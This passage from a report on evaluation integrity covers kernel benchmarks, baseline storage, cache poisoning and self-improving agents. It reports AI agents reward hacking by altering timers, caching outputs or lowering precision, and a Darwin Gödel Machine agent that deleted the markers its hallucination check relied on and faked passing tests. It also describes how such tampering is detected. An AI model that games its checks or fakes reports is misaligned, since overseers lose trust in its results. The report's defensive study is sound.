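More detailed evidence comes from GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a neural network's calculations on a graphics processor. Developers now use AI agents to write them. The agent proposes a kernel, a harness checks the output and measures the running time, and the agent tries again. Each attempt gives the agent another chance to find a weakness in how the harness measures time.

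Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, describe a benchmark from the chip maker NVIDIA with 235 kernel problems taken from 124 AI models. When they ran their own optimising agents on it, their checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%, for reward hacking:

| Type | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating with less precision than the problem requires | 259 | 6.4% |
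| Altering the timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Moving work to a queue that the timer did not cover | 100 | 2.5% |
| Returning cached outputs | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other | 29 | 0.7% |

A lower-precision kernel does run faster, but its answers are less accurate, so the remedy is a stricter accuracy check. The other 330 submissions, about 8% of the total, made a kernel look faster than it was.

Those false times arose because the harness checks a kernel's output in one run and measures its speed in others. The speedup is meaningful only if the kernel does the same work in all of them. Kernels with cached outputs had done the calculation earlier and returned a stored answer during the timed run. Other submissions did the calculation outside the timed interval. Where the agent had altered the timing functions, the kernel did the work but the recorded time was wrong. Lin and colleagues do not estimate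 how many such submissions their checks missed.

In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) let their agents edit only the kernel and kept the harness, data and reference program fixed. Some early runs still showed speedups of more than 1000x on a kernel for mixture-of-experts models, which send each input to a few specialised parts of the network. The harness reused the same inputs in every repetition, so the kernel could store its first answer and return it again. The kernel's measured time was therefore wrong, even though the baseline was protected.

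The team then added rules to the agents' instructions that banned such shortcuts and, where a cache would also be useful in practice, required separate timings with and without it. An instruction is a weaker safeguard than a technical barrier, and no person on the team reviewed the kernel code.

A huge speedup can also come from a valid optimization. One of the team's final kernels, which picks the 2,048 most relevant items from a longer list, was 1,101 times as fast as the reference program. If the list has 2,048 items or fewer, the right answer is to pick them all, so the kernel skips the scoring that the reference still performs. Unlike a cached answer, which is right only for the input that produced it, this shortcut gives the right answer for every list that short.

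The reference program was also slow. FlashInfer, an established library of kernels, was 52 times as fast as the reference on the same task, so the new kernel was about 21 times as fast as FlashInfer. On the mixture-of-experts task, the team's final kernel was 93 times as fast as the reference but only 1.71 times as fast as FlashInfer in an official contest. A speedup is more informative if the baseline is a program that people would otherwise use.

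Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *CANN Bench*, describe a similar benchmark for Huawei's Ascend chips, with 53 operations and 1,060 test cases. Besides caching and altered timing, they guard against submissions that pass the work to a fast library already on the machine. The measured time is then accurate, but it is the library's time and not the submitted kernel's. Their harness gives credit for speed only when it can attribute the time to the submitted kernel. They report no rates for any of these failures.

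### Protecting the clock and changing the inputs

Lin and colleagues check before and after each submission runs that the timing functions have not been replaced. Each submission runs in its own process and cannot affect later ones. The harness prepares the reference outputs and reference times separately, which makes them much harder for a submission to change than a script in the agent's workspace.

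To prevent caching, the harness checks correctness several times on random inputs and copies the inputs to a new place in memory before each timed run. Copying defeats a cache that looks up results by the input's location but not one that uses the input's values, so Lin and colleagues also have a language model read the code for signs of caching. CANN Bench has an optional second accuracy test with fresh inputs, but its default leaderboard runs omit it.

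Some defences also disadvantage legitimate kernels. Lin and colleagues forbid kernels to use several GPU queues at once, so that all work is timed, even though doing so can speed up some programs legitimately. They accept this restriction because they expect large language-model kernels to gain little from using several queues. Gao and colleagues also restrict the technique because their software cannot yet monitor every queue reliably.

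A person reviews any kernel that Lin and colleagues consider adopting as a new baseline. This review matters because a falsely fast baseline would make legitimate kernels look like regressions, rather than exaggerating their speedups as a falsely slow one would.

### Timing the whole system

Another remedy is to measure the complete system that uses the kernel. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) took 31 tasks from real changes to open-source AI software. Each agent's kernel was put into that software, and a separate process sent requests and timed the responses. The measured time runs until the response arrives, so it includes the kernel's work wherever that work takes place. Cached outputs would probably spoil the model's answers, which the benchmark also tests. The argument is convincing, but Huang and colleagues did not test it by attacking their own harness.

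Their results also show that a narrow test can miss many failures. On average, the agents' kernels passed all the unit tests in 43% of tasks but met the full requirements for correctness, model accuracy and speed in only 19%. The baseline was the version that the software's own developers had accepted. Kernels that passed the unit tests had an average speedup over this baseline of 1.06 for the first piece of a response and 0.96 for the rest.

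In an experiment reported in an appendix to *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), agents optimised 43 kernels for speed in isolation, and the team then measured how fast complete models trained with those kernels. In 73.8% of cases, the kernel was faster on its own but training was not. The gap between the success rates on the isolated test and in training grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 optimisation steps to 57.8 after 100. Asking the agents to review their own work for reward hacking lowered the share of mismatches from 78.5% to about 60% in two configurations, but did not lower it in two others.

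Zhao and colleagues label all these mismatches reward hacking, but some were probably honest improvements that made little difference to the whole. If a kernel takes up a share p of the total running time and becomes s times as fast, the speedup of the whole system is

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

If a kernel takes 5% of the total time and becomes twice as fast, the overall speedup is only 1.026. Random variation could easily hide such a small gain, and the study counted any training speedup of 1.0 or less as a failure.

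The same dilution can hide a regression. To allow for noise, Huang and colleagues accept a system speedup of 0.98 or more. A kernel that takes 5% of the running time could therefore take 40% longer and still pass. A team responsible for the kernel also needs to time it separately.

### A limit calculated from the hardware

Even an accurate speedup depends on the baseline program, which changes with software updates. Gao and colleagues give the example of a kernel whose speedup falls from 2 to 1.4 because the reference software has improved. Both their benchmark and NVIDIA's therefore add a reference point that software updates do not move: the shortest time in which the chip could do the work. Lin and colleagues calculate it as

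T_limit = max(operations / peak operations per second, bytes moved / peak bytes per second)

One of their problems involves moving about 126 megabytes, which takes at least 0.016 ms because the chip's memory can transfer 8 terabytes per second. The arithmetic takes at least 0.06 ms. The chip can do both at once, so the whole problem takes at least 0.06 ms, the longer of the two times. Gao and colleagues apply the same idea to six parts of the Ascend chip that work in parallel.

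Both benchmarks then score the candidate's time, T_cand, against the limit and the baseline time, T_base:

score = (T_base − T_limit) / (T_cand − T_limit + T_base − T_limit)

A candidate that matches the baseline time scores 0.5, and one that reaches the calculated minimum time scores 1. A measured time below that minimum triggers a review, since either the measurement or the calculation must be wrong. The same check applies to the baseline, so it can also reveal an impossibly fast baseline.

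The limit catches only extreme errors. Lin and colleagues note that a kernel can be 10 times as fast as the PyTorch reference and still take more than 10 times as long as the limit. The timer could miss 90% of that kernel's work without producing an impossible result.

A limit on how fast a program can run also cannot reveal that a baseline is too slow, because any program can take longer. Suppose the limit is 50 microseconds and both the baseline and the candidate take 100. The score is 0.5. If someone doubles the recorded baseline to 200, the score rises to 0.75. This is a smaller distortion than in the speedup, which would double, but the check does not flag the change. It also would not have caught the lengthened baseline in Thaman's example.

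The calculated limit may be wrong. Lin and colleagues derive it from the size and shape of the data and ignore the values, so a kernel could legitimately beat it by taking advantage of repeated values. Conversely, heat and power restrictions may prevent any real kernel from reaching it.

Both benchmarks also allow new baselines as software improves. If the limit is 50 microseconds, a kernel that takes 75 microseconds scores 0.67 against a baseline of 100 microseconds but 0.55 against a baseline of 80 microseconds. Anyone comparing scores from different releases needs to know which baseline each score used, and NVIDIA had not published its baselines when its benchmark came out.

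## Shared storage for baselines, caches and past results

A speed test can time the old program again in each session, but most regression checks read their baseline from storage. Rerunning the old version may be slow or expensive, and a shared copy gives everyone the same standard. However, one wrong entry in that copy can distort everyone's comparisons.

### What regression systems store

| Stored item | Purpose | What a wrong entry can do |
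|---|---|---|
| Baseline score or snapshot | Comparison with each new candidate | Distort every comparison until someone replaces it |
| Score history | Averages and change-point detection | Shift the average, or hide or invent a change |
| Cache of packages or outputs | Saving time on later runs | Supply a different scorer, or outputs from an older version |
| Run or alert status | Deciding what to release or investigate | Make a failure look like a pass |

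A wrong baseline can affect many decisions, while a wrong candidate score affects only one unless that candidate becomes the next baseline. If the stored baseline is 87 instead of 90 and the tolerance is 2 points, as in the earlier example, every candidate that scores at least 85 but below 88 passes when it should fail. The error affects every branch and team that reads the same copy until someone corrects it. A rolling average reduces such an error but doesn't remove it. If the baseline is the average of the last three releases, one stored score that is 6 points too low lowers the baseline by 2 points for the next three comparisons.

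### Climate REF's two-part baselines

The Climate Rapid Evaluation Framework (Climate REF) is open software for evaluating climate models. According to *Climate* (2026), a report on its quality checklist, the framework comes from a task team set up for CMIP7, the latest phase of an international project that compares climate models. Each evaluation is a program called a diagnostic. One, for example, calculates a model's average sea surface temperature and compares it with observations. Diagnostics therefore act as scorers, and the regression baselines check that a change to their code has not accidentally changed their results.

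Climate REF's *Regression baselines and the CI coupling gate* describes a baseline with two parts. The project keeps the first part, three small text files containing the diagnostic's results, in its Git repository, where reviewers can see any change line by line. Before saving these files, the software replaces machine-specific paths with placeholders and rounds numbers to seven significant figures, so a laptop and a server should produce matching files.

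The second part is the diagnostic's large output files, such as data grids and images. They go into an online store that anyone can read, and each file's name is its content hash. According to *climate_ref_core.regression*, Climate REF's documentation of the code as of November 2026, the software recomputes the hash after each download and rejects the file if the hash doesn't match its name. An intruder with write access could delete or add files, but could not change a file's contents unnoticed.

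A short file called a manifest ties the two parts together. It is in the repository beside the text files and records:

- the content hashes of the text files
- the content hashes and sizes of the large files
- a hash of the catalogue that lists the input datasets
- a test case version, which has to rise before the baseline may change
- the version of the diagnostic that produced the baseline.

The manifest includes the catalogue's hash because a baseline is correct only for the inputs that produced it. If someone replaces the input data but keeps the old results, the manifest no longer matches.

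### How the gate decides

Diagnostics can take a long time, so Climate REF doesn't rerun them for each pull request. Instead, a program called the gate compares the manifest in the pull request with the one on the main branch. It then marks the test case as failed, skips it or triggers a replay.

A replay downloads the large files and repeats only the last step of the diagnostic, which extracts the results from those files. It then compares the new text files with the saved ones. Numbers may differ by up to one part in 100,000, or 0.00015 °C for an average temperature of 15 °C. The limit was one part in a million until July 2026, when the project loosened it because different machines gave slightly different answers.

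The gate works through these conditions roughly in order:

| What the gate finds | Large files in the store | No large files |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has deleted the manifest | Fail | Fail |
| The text files or the input catalogue do not match their hashes | Fail | Fail |
| The diagnostic's code has a different version from the one in the manifest | Fail | Fail |
| The baseline is new | Replay | Skip |
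| A version number has gone down | Fail | Fail |
| The test case version has gone up | Replay | Skip |
| The text files have changed but the test case version has not | Fail | Fail |
| Only the extraction code has changed | Replay | Skip |
| Nothing relevant has changed | Skip | Skip |

TFX skips the comparison when it finds no baseline, and the first row closes that loophole. In Climate REF, deleting a manifest that exists on the main branch counts as a failure, but the gate can still skip a test case that never had a manifest.

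### An unauthorised edit

Suppose a contributor introduces a mistake into the extraction code, and a diagnostic that used to report a temperature error of 0.42 °C now reports 0.61 °C. The gate triggers a replay, the results don't match, and the pull request fails. The contributor assumes the new figure is right and changes 0.42 to 0.61 in the saved text file. The file no longer matches its hash in the manifest, so the gate fails the pull request again.

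Updating the hash makes the manifest match the text file, but the gate also compares it with the main branch's manifest and detects that the results have changed while the test case version has not. The contributor can proceed only by raising the version, which explicitly requests a new baseline.

The replay would then pass, because the faulty code produces 0.61. Like Jest, the gate cannot distinguish a correction from a mistake. But a reviewer now sees a changed result and a higher version number in the same pull request, and can ask why the figure changed.

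### An authorised update

Now suppose that 0.42 was wrong and the contributor has corrected the diagnostic's calculation. Climate REF's *Testing Diagnostics* sets out how to replace the baseline:

1. The contributor reruns the diagnostic with an option that replaces the saved text files, raises the test case version and opens a pull request. The contributor also raises the diagnostic's own version, because its calculation has changed.
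2. A maintainer starts a job called "mint" on that branch. The job runs the diagnostic, uploads the large files and adds their hashes to the manifest.
3. The gate replays the new large files and confirms that they produce the new text files.
4. A reviewer examines the changes, and a maintainer merges them.

Climate REF's *Changelog* describes a tool, added in September 2026, that makes the last step easier. It shows old and new images side by side and, for each variable in a data file, gives the largest difference and the number of cells that changed. This lets reviewers check large files that Git could not usefully display. The tool labels differences of about one part in a billion or less as "noise" so that they don't distract from real changes.

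Since October 2026, the mint job has automatically raised the test case version whenever the text files change. This saves a step, but a version increase no longer shows that a person meant to change the baseline. That evidence now has to come from the decision to run the job and from the pull request review.

### One job with write access

Anyone can open a pull request, and CI may run its code before a maintainer has read it. If that run had the store's credentials, hostile code could copy them and use them later. Climate REF therefore runs the gate and the replays without credentials. Only the mint job can write to the store. A maintainer has to start it by hand, and a reviewer has to approve it. It does not run on the main branch or on pull requests from forks, which are the separate copies of a repository where outsiders usually work.

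The mint job runs the diagnostic code on the chosen branch, so the person who approves the job has to trust that code. Anyone with the credentials can also mint from their own computer, which bypasses the approval step. Even then, the new baseline takes effect for everyone only when a changed manifest reaches the main branch.

The reports that compare old and new baselines have less protection. They are in a separate store under ordinary names, and each new report overwrites the last, so readers cannot verify them by content hash. Changes to the text files also appear in the pull request, where a reviewer can check them independently.

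### What the nightly check adds

Every night, a job without credentials replays all the baselines that have large files, which covers changes the gate doesn't catch. The gate triggers a replay when someone changes the diagnostic's package or the core regression code, but upgrading an outside library can alter the results without changing either. The nightly job would detect this if the library affected the extraction step.

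The gate and the nightly job do not repeat the diagnostic's main calculation. A separate, slower set of tests does, starting from the input data. The nightly job therefore checks that the stored files still produce the stored results, but not that a fresh run would produce the same results.

### Gaps in the design

The third step of the authorised update doesn't happen automatically. The mint job commits the new manifest with GitHub's default token, and GitHub deliberately doesn't start workflows for such commits. According to the baseline documentation, someone has to push another commit or restart the gate by hand. If nobody does, a reviewer could merge a new baseline that no replay has checked.

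Baselines without large files get even less checking. Climate REF says that its gate fails closed, but it makes an exception for these baselines because outside contributors cannot mint. In the June 2026 version, *climate_ref_core.regression.gate* called for a full rerun if someone raised the test case version and there were no large files, but the pull request workflow only printed a warning because a full run was too demanding for it. The project removed the rerun option in August, and the current code skips the case with a message to maintainers that review of the text changes is the only remaining check.

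A replay can also miss a change to the main calculation, because it starts from files that the old calculation produced. To address this, Climate REF added the diagnostic's version to the manifest in late June 2026. If the author raises the version in the code, the gate fails until someone creates a new baseline. If the author forgets to raise it, the replay can still pass, and only the slower tests would reveal the change.

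Those slower tests skip any case whose input catalogue or baseline is missing, so contributors don't have to download every dataset. Until September 2026, they could also pass silently when test data was missing or out of date. A strict option now stops the download step if any data is missing.

No gate can correct an error that was already in the baseline. Until October 2026, two Climate REF diagnostics swapped the model's results with the observations for some models. A baseline from an affected run would have contained the swap, so later runs with the same error would have matched it. Several ROUGE packages once had a similar bug that swapped summaries and references.

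### Errors in the record of past results

Climate REF also keeps a database of past runs, and its changelog gives two examples of unintentional errors in those records. Before version 0.15.0, the software could record a diagnostic as successful when its results had failed to load, so the database showed a pass with no values. Versions 0.18.0 to 0.20.3, released between September 4 and October 29, 2026, could list the wrong input datasets for a run, though the scores might still be right.

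Upgrading fixes the second error only for new runs. Anyone with affected records has to run a separate repair program, and Climate REF advises them to back up the database first. A team that fixes a bug in its harness may similarly have to find and correct old results, or the harness will still compare later candidates with a faulty baseline.

Deleting the old results would remove evidence of what had gone wrong. Since July 2026, Climate REF users have been able to retract an input dataset rather than delete it, which excludes it from new runs but keeps its links to old ones.

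### CI caches and who can write to them

CI services also store files between runs. Downloading and building the same packages each time is slow, so a run can save them in a cache for later runs to restore. GitHub's *Dependency caching reference*, in an edition for server software that GitHub retired in July 2026, explains how this works. Each cache entry has a key, a name that often includes a hash of the file listing the project's packages. Nobody can change the contents of an existing entry, but a run can create a new one under a new key. A run can also be set to accept the most recent entry with a similar key when it finds no exact match.

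Climate REF's store is similar, but it computes the hash from the stored file, so anyone can check that the contents are right. GitHub's example computes the hash from the package list, so a matching key shows that the run specified the right packages but doesn't verify the contents of the folder it received.

The main protection is a set of branch rules that limit which caches a run can restore. A run can restore caches from its own branch and the default branch, and a pull request run can also restore them from the pull request's target branch. Caches created by a pull request can be restored only by later runs of the same pull request, so an outsider's changes normally cannot reach anyone else through the cache. But every branch can read the default branch's cache, so the safety of all runs depends on who can write to it.

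Until June 2026, outsiders could sometimes write to the shared cache indirectly. Anyone can trigger certain workflows that belong to the default branch, for example by commenting on an issue. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) explains that these workflows had permission to write to the cache. An outsider who could influence the code that such a workflow ran could leave a harmful entry there. A more trusted workflow might later restore the entry and run it with access to production secrets.

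GitHub now gives these workflows read-only access to the shared cache. If one tries to save an entry, GitHub logs a warning and the job continues. Workflows that start on a schedule or when a collaborator pushes code can still write to the cache. Fewer people can therefore alter it, but there is still no proof that the entries a run restores are correct.

A regression check is at risk if it loads its scorer from the cache. The team could review the scorer's code, pin its version and see no change in the repository, yet run a different scorer if the cached copy has changed. If the baseline score was stored before that change, the altered scorer affects only the candidate's score.

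### The Ultralytics compromise

In December 2024 an attacker used a build cache to put malicious code into Ultralytics, a widely used Python package for computer vision. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) dates the attack to December 4–7 and reports that the malicious versions were available for more than 12 hours. The code used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024) reports that people noticed a difference between the project's code on GitHub and the published package. Another user found that the new version kept the processor at 100% usage.

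The best account of the cause is *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) by PyPI, the public index that distributed the package. It describes two rounds of the attack, each with two malicious versions. In the first round, the project's own automated workflow built and published the package, but the attacker had tampered with the cache that the build used. According to GitGuardian's *The Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack*, the attackers had write access to the repository but did not use it directly; they extracted secrets from the CI system and later used them to alter the cache.

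In the second round, the attacker published directly to PyPI with an old access token. The project had probably stopped needing the token when it adopted a newer publishing method, but nobody had revoked it.

The first two versions had attestations, which correctly recorded that the project's usual workflow had published the package. They did not show whether the files that the workflow took from the cache were safe. Similarly, a signed record that a certain harness produced a score would not show whether the harness had loaded an altered scorer.

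The attestations still helped investigators narrow the search by showing that the malicious code had entered through the source repository or during the build. The second pair of versions had no attestations and no matching activity in the repository, so investigators could tell that the attacker had used another route. PyPI expects attestations to prevent more attacks once installation tools can check packages against their expected provenance and detect when it is missing.

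PyPI advises projects to avoid shared caches when building and releasing software, to pin dependencies by version and checksum, and to use short-lived credentials. A team could apply the advice on caches to regression checks by installing the scorer afresh for any run that decides a release and using the cache for everyday tests. Checksums would also help, provided the software verifies the files after restoring them from the cache.

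GitHub's 2026 change might not have stopped this attack. It restricts workflows that outsiders can trigger, but according to GitGuardian, the attackers used stolen secrets to alter the cache. The outcome would have depended on what those secrets allowed them to do.

### Flaws in MLflow's permission checks

Teams often keep scores, model files and logs in an experiment tracker, a shared server where they can compare runs. MLflow is a common choice. Six advisories from 2026 describe flaws that let people read or alter other users' data on such a server. Four of them cover integrity flaws, which let someone change or add to the stored record.

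The flaw that bears most directly on baselines has a severity of 9.0 out of 10. OSV's *CVE-2026-2651* (2026) explains that, in one server configuration, MLflow did not check permissions for large uploads, so a logged-in user could overwrite other users' files. If a team stored its baseline model or outputs there, that user could have replaced them. The advisory gives 3.10.0 as the fixed version but also lists 3.10.1 as affected, so administrators would be wise to install a version later than 3.10.1.

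The other three integrity flaws let people add false information:

- OSV's *GHSA-75cm-x2w3-8mgf* (2026) reports that parts of the server required no login even when the administrator had turned authentication on. Safety's *MLflow* (2026) adds that an outsider could cancel jobs and insert false traces, which are records of what an AI application did during a run.
- GitLab's *CVE-2025-15381* (2026) describes how any logged-in user could attach assessments to traces in experiments that the user had no permission to access. An assessment can be a score, so a false one could distort an average.
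- GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Mlflow package* covers a flaw that let any logged-in user add dataset records to another person's run. This could misstate which data a score came from, but MLflow correctly refused the same user's attempt to add a score.

The remaining two flaws concern confidentiality. One, in OSV's *CVE-2026-33866* (2026), let users download model files without permission. The other, also in GitLab's list, exposed the files from another user's run. Neither let anyone change a stored result, but someone could have read the hidden answers if a team kept them among those files.

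Most of these flaws have a similar cause. MLflow checked permissions separately for different routes into the server, and some had no check or an incomplete one. An administrator who tested only the usual way of recording a score would have found the protection working. Diffusers had the same weakness because it checked for remote code in one step and loaded the code in another.

All six advisories describe possible attacks rather than actual ones. There is no known public case of someone deliberately altering a stored baseline to hide a regression in an AI system. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because a baseline that is slightly too low only makes more candidates pass, which is harder to notice than the overloaded processor that Ultralytics users could investigate.

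## Agents that edit the code that scores and selects them

Some AI agents use stored scores to decide which version of their own code to build on next. They change the agent harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code that help the model do a task, but not the model itself. An evaluation harness measures how well the model did. The two harnesses can share files and logs, so an edit to the agent harness can distort what the evaluation harness measures.

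### The self-improvement loop

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a coding agent that rewrites its own Python code. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) repeats five steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few children.
2. A language model reads the parent's log from a benchmark task and proposes an improvement.
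3. The parent carries out the proposal on its own code, which produces a child.
4. An evaluation harness tests the child on 10 programming tasks, and on about 50 more if it does well enough. On SWE-bench Verified, the strongest agents attempt 200.
5. The child joins the archive with its score, provided that it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. DGM could not edit the archive or the rule for picking parents. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the design so that agents can also rewrite the procedure that proposes changes, but its main experiments also kept the rule for picking parents fixed.

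### How one false score spreads

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) gives DGM's selection rule. The chance of picking an agent is proportional to

σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c)

where s is its score from 0 to 1, c is its number of children, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A childless agent that solves 30% of tasks has a weight of 0.12. If the archive records 50% by mistake, the weight is 0.50, and DGM picks that agent about four times as often as it should. After three children the weight falls to 0.125, so the rule limits the effect of a single wrong entry.

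A fault in the agent's own code is harder to guard against, because the agent's children inherit it. Suppose an edit adds 15 points to the recorded score of any agent that carries it. An agent that solves 30% of tasks then records 45% and outranks an agent without the edit that solves 40%. Its children carry the same 15 points, so comparing a child with its parent gives the correct difference and doesn't reveal the error. To find the error, someone has to compare the agent with another branch or rescore it with a clean scorer. DGM built one generation on another without a person approving each step.

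*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) constructs a chain of updates that can continue indefinitely, with every step raising the measured score and lowering the true one. This proves that such a chain can exist, but not that real agents tend to follow one.

An agent can also be the wrong choice of parent even when its score is accurate. DGM assumes that agents that are better at coding will also be better at improving themselves. But *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), a review of the evidence for self-improvement, points out that an agent's own score can differ from how well its descendants perform.

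### Deleted markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine

DGM's creators reported that one agent defeated a check on its own behaviour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model behind DGM, sometimes made up a tool call and its result instead of running the tool when its input grew very long. In one log it listed six passing tests that had never run. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, adds that these fake logs stayed in the agent's context, so it later treated its changes as tested.

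Zhang and colleagues set DGM to fix the problem of fake tool calls and changed the score to reward progress. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. For each task, it could earn one point if the log showed no sign of a fake call, and a second if the model also used a real tool every time. To make fakes detectable, the agent's code added special markers to the record of each real tool call. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a call.

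Over 150 rounds, one agent legitimately reached a score of 1.67 out of 2, partly by removing fake calls from the model's output. Another scored a perfect 2 after two changes in its lineage. It had deleted the markers the check relied on, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the check found nothing even though the problem remained.

The agent could cheat without editing the scorer because the scorer relied on evidence from code that the agent could edit. SWE-bench's harness similarly relied on a report from inside the agent's container. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the code was visible. The scorer also treated missing evidence as a favorable result. A check that first confirmed that the markers appeared beside real tool calls would have rejected runs where they were missing.

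The edit looked like a cleanup. It replaced the markers with a structured record of the same tool name, input and result, and a reviewer who did not know what the markers were for might well have approved it. The researchers caught it because DGM keeps a record of every change and its parent. Their detailed account of one such agent shows how the failure works, but they do not report how often it happens.

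### Classifying and detecting harness tampering

In 2026 another group of researchers tried to measure how often self-improving agents make edits like this. They classified each suspect edit by which of five functional roles in the harness it affects and which of seven obligations it violates. The roles include execution, evaluation and recording. The obligations include authorization, provenance, completeness, procedural integrity (following the required procedure) and representational fidelity (keeping records that match what happened). DGM's deletion of the markers would probably fall under recording and violate completeness, because the log lost information that the check needed.

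The researchers call all such edits harness tampering, whatever the agent's intent and whether or not it benefits. This makes the term broader than score tampering. An edit that drops failed steps from a log would count even if the agent meant no harm and its score stayed the same.

To test whether language models can detect these edits, the team inserted matched pairs, one tampered and one benign, into real changes from self-improving agents. When the auditing model knew which lines to judge, Claude Opus 5 did best, with 90.4% accuracy, and the weakest prompted model managed 53.7%. Searching a whole change for tampered edits was harder. The prompted models found between 24.8% and 86.7% of them, and the better ones also raised more false alarms:

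| Auditing model | Tampered edits found | Benign edits flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.7% | 9.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, after special training | 83.4% | 81.2% |

The share of tampering a model finds means little without its false positive rate, as the last row shows. Training raised the share Qwen found from 48.2% to 83.4%, but the trained model flagged benign edits almost as often as tampered ones.

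### Findings in published runs

The team then had Luna audit the published runs of four self-improving systems. Luna was less accurate than Sol but cost 3.2% as much on the search task. The four systems were DGM, HyperAgents, ADAS (in which a fixed agent writes new agents) and AFlow (which designs workflows). The team also added ScientistOne, an automated research system that edits its workspace and shared settings but does not evolve its own harness.

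| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Benign edits per iteration that could explain the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 3 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 5 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 15 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 20 |
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | 29 |

The last column is a test of the rates. An iteration counts as tampered if Luna flags even one edit in it, and Luna flagged 6.3% of the benign edits in the controlled test. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag among n benign edits is

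1 − (1 − 0.063)ⁿ

For ten edits, this is about 48%. Three benign edits per iteration would be enough to produce AFlow's whole rate, so that rate is compatible with no tampering. It would take 29 benign edits per iteration to produce ADAS's rate.

The ADAS findings are also too evenly spread across iterations to fit random false alarms well. If random false alarms accounted for all 1.12 findings per iteration, about 31% of iterations would have no finding, but only about 15% had none. ADAS may tamper regularly, or Luna may keep misjudging some feature that most ADAS changes share.

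Other errors could make the rates too high or too low. Luna missed a quarter of the inserted tampering, so it may have missed real cases too. The benign edits in the test were counterparts of tampered ones, and Luna may be less likely to flag ordinary code wrongly. The researchers checked a sample of Luna's findings on real changes by hand, but the rates in the table come from Luna's own counts. These rates are better read as the share of iterations that deserve human review than as the share in which an agent cheated.

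A finding also does not mean that the agent changed the score that selected it. In HyperAgents, 59% of the findings concerned evaluation code, but *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) notes that both DGM and HyperAgents keep the criterion for success outside the loop. Many of these edits therefore probably affected tests and checks in the agent's own files. Such edits could mislead the agent about its work but could not directly change the official result.

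### Findings that persist

Atinafu and Cohen tested agents in single episodes, so a changed scorer could falsify only one result. In a self-improvement loop, an edit can stay in the code for dozens of generations. The audit traced the final best agent's ancestry and counted the findings still present in every system except ADAS, whose published files do not show which agent descended from which. An average of 3.5 findings remained in DGM and 5.2 in HyperAgents, compared with 0.3 in AFlow, whose runs were much shorter. In both DGM and HyperAgents, some findings from the first ten iterations lasted until the end of runs of 80 to 100 iterations.

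False alarms also accumulate along a lineage. At Luna's error rate, about 56 benign edits in an agent's ancestry would produce 3.5 false findings on average, and about 83 would produce 5.2. The fact that an edit persists is also weak evidence that it is harmful, because harmless edits survive just as easily.

DGM's improvement does not seem to be an artefact of its scorer, because an edit that only exploited one benchmark would be unlikely to help on another. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used in that run, against 14.2% for the original agent. Transfer in the other direction was weaker, with the best agent from the Polyglot run scoring 24.5% on SWE-bench against 20.0% for the original. The improvement on SWE-bench also held when Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the model used during the search, with the original agent scoring 19.0% and the best agent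 59.5%.

### Gates inside the loop

Newer systems put a regression check between generations. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that may change at most 12 files at a time. Before testing a change, the system confirms that protected files are identical byte for byte. It then scores the new version on tasks the agent has used for improvement and on held-out tasks. It rejects the version if either score falls by more than 0.03 or if the cost exceeds 1.5 times that of the current version. It holds any gain of more than 0.3 for human review.

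Holding back large gains is a sensible precaution, since DGM's deleted markers produced a sudden perfect score, but a smaller false gain would pass. The tolerance also lets losses accumulate, as in any chain of baselines. If the system compares each version only with the last, ten accepted changes could lose up to 30 percentage points, and five could multiply the cost by 7.6. *RRSI* (2026) addresses part of this problem by adjusting the baseline for noise before it accepts a change.

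*Self-Harness* (2026) keeps the model, the evaluator and the benchmark's rules fixed while the agent edits its harness. Pass rates rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. According to the paper, higher-stakes changes would need a stronger acceptance check than requiring that the pass rate not fall.

### Whether evolved harnesses are better

Even with an honest scorer, a loop can report progress that comes from repeated attempts. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared harness evolution with simpler ways to spend the same budget. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the command-line benchmark, and averaged the results of three models:

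| Method | Without test results | With test results, any attempt correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Original harness, five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Original harness, five successive revisions | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution, five rounds | 67.4% | 79.0% |

Given a single attempt at each task, the evolved harness scored 69.7%, only about 2 points above the original. Harness evolution seems to add more than 11 points when test results are available, but trying five times with the unchanged harness adds more than 14.

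They also evolved harnesses on 45 tasks, used another 10 to choose the best one, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after evolution. This is the right kind of test, but with only 34 tasks, each is worth almost 3 percentage points, so the experiment could easily miss a modest gain.

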